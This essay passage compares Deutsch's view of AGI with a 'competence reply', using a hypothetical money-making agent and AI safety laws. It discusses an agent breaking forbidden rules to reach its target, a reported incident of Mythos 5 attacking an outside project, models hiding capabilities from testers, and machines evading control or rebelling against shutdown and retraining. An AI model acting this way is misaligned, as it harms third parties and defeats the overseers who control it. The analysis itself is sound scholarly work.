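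Defenders of the competence reply would expect the same routine skill and the same accidents. But they would also expect the agent to look for other ways to make money when the permitted ones stopped working, including some that its owner had forbidden or never thought of. If it foresaw that the bank was about to close its account, it might move the money first. They don't think the way people built it means it must fail at some point.

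Neither side has commented on this agent, so the table infers their answers from what they have written about machines in general.

| Prediction about the agent | Deutsch | Competence reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It compares suppliers and sets prices at least as well as most people. | Yes | Yes | Same |
| It can do harm if its owner forgets to give it a necessary rule. | Yes | Yes | Same |
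| It never drops the $1 million target because it has found something more worthwhile to do. | Yes | Yes | Same |
| When the permitted routes fail, it breaks a clear rule to reach the target. | Only by malfunction | Sometimes, because it works | Different |
| Skilled people who may do whatever they like to stop it will succeed within 30 days. | Yes | Not reliably | Different |
| It never comes up with anything really new. | Yes | No | Untestable as stated |
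| It will cause a catastrophe if it is competent enough. | No | Yes | Untestable as stated |

People who fear the paperclip maximizer and people who laugh at it both expect this agent to keep trying to make money without asking whether money is worth making. They disagree about whether never questioning its goal makes the agent weak.

The July incident supports the competence reply's prediction about rules, because Mythos 5 attacked an outside project when the permitted routes had failed. But later models hardly ever did this in simulations, so the behavior depends heavily on how people train the agent. Deutsch could also call every violation a malfunction. The company could test this by giving the agent some rules that limited its profits and others that were just as easy to break but didn't affect them. A faulty agent should break both kinds about equally often. If it mainly broke the rules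 that limited its profits, the violations would be part of how it pursued the target.

The prediction about stopping the agent is the most important one for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that followers of Deutsch gave the agent a 5 percent chance of lasting 30 days against skilled opponents, and defenders of the competence reply gave it 40 percent. The agent's survival would be eight times as likely on the defenders' view (0.40 / 0.05), but its defeat would be only about 1.6 times as likely on Deutsch's view (0.95 / 0.60). People would have to stop the agent in five separate trials to outweigh one trial in which it survived. Deutsch agrees with Popper that evidence doesn't make a theory probable, so he would instead say that his theory rules out the agent's survival and that one clear case would refute it. But he would have to accept the 30 days, or name another period, before anyone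 ran the trial.

The two untestable predictions need more revision. In the interview with TNO, Deutsch said that AI "can't create something new". When the interviewer pointed out that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch answered that it had probably done so by matching chemical properties to those of bacteria, which isn't explanatory knowledge. In other cases of this kind, he said, people had programmed the knowledge in beforehand, "although perhaps not deliberately". If programmers can put knowledge into a machine without noticing, we can credit them with anything it discovers. Deutsch could make the claim testable by agreeing in advance on what would count as new, such as a profitable, patented product that nobody on a panel of experts had thought of.

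Defenders of the competence reply have a similar problem with "competent enough". If the agent caused no catastrophe, they could always say it wasn't competent enough. They need to name a kind of system, the access it would have, the damage it would do and how long that would take.

### From a definition to a fact

Doubting that AGI is a coherent concept doesn't settle whether AI could be catastrophic. Pinker told Walker that the concept is incoherent because intelligence is "a gadget", an algorithm that can solve certain problems in certain environments and maybe not others. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he went further, concluding that there will be no AGI and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets." But even if no gadget is ever good at everything, one might still be extremely good at attacking power grids. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI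 World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepts something like Pinker's premise without drawing his reassuring conclusion. Cowen isn't convinced that AGI is well defined but is "completely willing to accept" that there is very powerful AI.

More examples appear in the comments under Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), where he argued at length with an anonymous supporter of Deutsch. The supporter quoted a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* predicting that super-fast AIs would never scan billions of documents creatively for meaning, "because they will not want to". If an AI is by definition someone with tastes of its own, it may well find the job tedious, though people do tedious jobs for pay. AI agents now search through documents all day. Deutsch could reply that they don't do it creatively. That would keep his sentence true, but it would still have misled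 anyone who relied on it to predict whether machines would take over this work.

The supporter also quoted Elliot Temple, a writer influenced by Deutsch. Temple holds that an AGI would be a universal creator of knowledge, as we are, so one with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. He concludes that it "won't be super powerful". But a company that ran a thousand of these machines would have the equivalent of a million people, possibly all working toward the same goal. A million people can do a lot of harm, even if they can't think of anything the rest of us couldn't.

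Häggström argued that if being universal explainers protected us from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. Deutsch's supporter objected that Deutsch had never argued this. The objection is fair, because Deutsch says only that better hardware can even out differences in speed and memory. But the chess example does show that being universal explainers doesn't by itself mean we will win.

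Earlier in the exchange, Häggström had made a similar mistake himself. The supporter asked whether an aligned AGI, one designed to share human goals, would still be able to think anything a human can. Häggström said yes, because "that's what it means to be an AGI". His answer follows from how he defines AGI, so it doesn't show whether engineers can fix a machine's goals without damaging its other abilities. Temple had claimed that they would have to sacrifice nearly all of those abilities. Häggström may well be right, but he would need evidence.

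Some people who worry about AI define a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in nearly every domain, and conclude that it would defeat us in a conflict. If conflict is one of the domains, that conclusion is true by definition and gives no information about whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

### GPT-8 and the story it would tell

Altman's question about GPT-8 was an attempt to get Deutsch to commit himself in advance. When they spoke on September 24, 2025, Altman asked him to imagine that the model had solved the problem and could tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", according to Windows Central. Altman added that its answer would still look just like a language model's output, and asked whether that would be enough. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether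 This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

This seems to conflict with Deutsch's view, reported by The Decoder, that nobody can test for AGI the way one tests software. He says we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. To test ordinary software, an engineer specifies the right output for a given input and checks whether the program produces it. Deutsch told TNO that this can't work for an AGI, because its job is to answer questions "we didn't even know to ask".

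Deutsch also expects any testing during the creation of an AGI to risk being "counterproductive, even immoral", as it is in the education of children. An AGI that spent its life earning rewards and avoiding punishments would be learning to satisfy an examiner. It would also have to be capable of disobedience, which is hard to test because taking the test is an act of obedience.

His two positions are consistent. He agrees with Turing that we'll know an AGI when we see one, and we can recognize something without having a rule for it. Nobody could give an examiner the correct theory of quantum gravity to compare with the model's answer, but physicists could judge the model's theory once they had it. The model's account of why it chose the problem would be harder to judge, because a language model can write a plausible one even if a user had assigned the problem. Somebody would need to check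 the account against the records of what the model had done.

This standard is hard to use for forecasting safety. If people can be confident of outthinking a machine only when it isn't a person, they need to know whether it is one before there is a fight. Although a brilliant theory with a convincing story might show that a machine is a person, the lack of one can't settle the question, because Deutsch says an AGI could refuse to display its abilities, and most human beings, who are all persons on his view, have never solved a problem in physics.

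If training a program to meet a testable objective might produce a person, we can't infer from a system's training that it isn't one. Deutsch's view that nobody will create an AGI this way suggests that we could rule out personhood in advance, by looking at how a program was made instead of how it behaves. But he agreed that a GPT-8 could qualify as a person, and it would presumably come from the same kind of training as its predecessors. He may have thought this would never happen, in which case he deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong.

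Tests of dangerous abilities have part of the same weakness, because a model may hide what it can do, or the testers may not know how to bring it out. But the testers can at least specify beforehand what they are looking for, such as whether the model breaks into a simulated network, and they can check this without deciding what sort of being the model is.

### Prudence or enslavement

Both sides could watch the agent for a year, agree about everything it did, and still disagree about what the company that owns it was allowed to do to it. The company might limit its spending, read its messages, keep an off switch, and retrain it whenever it seemed to pursue anything but the $1 million.

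If the agent is like Siri, Deutsch sees nothing wrong with any of this, since oppressing Siri with humiliating tasks may be weird but doesn't harm it. But he thinks making an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as bad as raising a child without the mental capacity to choose his own path in life. The same would presumably go for an AGI that couldn't help selling things. It would have the right to rebel, and he expects that sooner or later some AGIs like it would.

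On Deutsch's view, the definition also changes the safety advice. Strict controls make a dangerous program safer, but they might provoke a person into revolt, and he thinks the way to prevent that is to give every person full rights. If we didn't know which we had built, either policy would be risky. Full rights might give property and legal protection to a machine that would only use them to pursue its target, while strict controls might enslave a person and give them a good reason to fight us.

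Häggström doubts that giving a machine our values would amount to slavery. In the same argument with Deutsch's supporter, he said that by this reasoning parents who succeeded in teaching their children good values would have enslaved them too. He sees no point in asking whether a machine's goals are its own, since ours come from our genes, our upbringing and everything else that has happened to us. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks shaping a mind is always wrong. But a well-raised child can grow up and reject what her parents taught her. Deutsch objects to taking away that ability, and some people want to take it away from machines by preventing them from ever changing their goals.

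The definition matters less when we have to choose between persuading a system and containing it, because we can test whether a system responds to reasons without first deciding whether it is a person. For example, a reminder that real people might be harmed greatly reduced Mythos 5's attacks early in a run, but had almost no effect once an attack was under way. Some human beings don't respond to reasons either, and open societies lock them up. They also quarantine people who have done nothing wrong but carry a dangerous disease. So if the company discovered that its agent was a person, it wouldn't have to remove every restriction at once. To keep any, it would need evidence of danger, a time limit and some way for the agent to appeal, as with a human being. But it could hardly justify retraining the agent to want nothing but money, since few people would accept that even as a punishment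 for murderers.

### Rules that don't mention persons

Chalmers grants that some verbal disputes are important, especially in law and contracts. He mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The man can't dismiss the question of what counts as an argument, because the answer decides whether he got what he paid for.

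Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate up to $100 billion in profit, according to Windows Central. Under that definition, Deutsch's "dumb arbitrage machine" would count as AGI if it made enough money, but a machine that solved quantum gravity might not if the theory were given away.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the word. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. One way a model can cause such an incident is by doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human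 did it. A court could apply this definition to the trading program or the shopkeeping agent without asking whether either had a mind.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers above that threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

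OpenAI rates its models by what they can do. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it could devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Evaluators only have to check whether the attack works and whether anyone has used the strategy before, though Deutsch might say that only a person can devise a new one. The UK AI Security Institute found that its network tests supported a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

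These revenue and computing thresholds could miss a small but dangerous model or a reckless developer with very little revenue. But officials can look up a company's revenue or estimate how much computing it uses, and they can change the thresholds if they prove wrong. Both sides could support such rules for current machines. Deutsch has himself called for supervision, and the rules would give defenders of the competence reply a standard that doesn't depend on what the machine is.

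The rules would work less well if a model turned out to be a person. SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as another way a model could cause a catastrophe, so the law treats that control as a protection for everyone else. Deutsch would regard the same control over a person as slavery, and might regard the evasion as an escape. To exempt persons, legislators would have to specify how to recognize one, and he doesn't think anyone can do that in advance.
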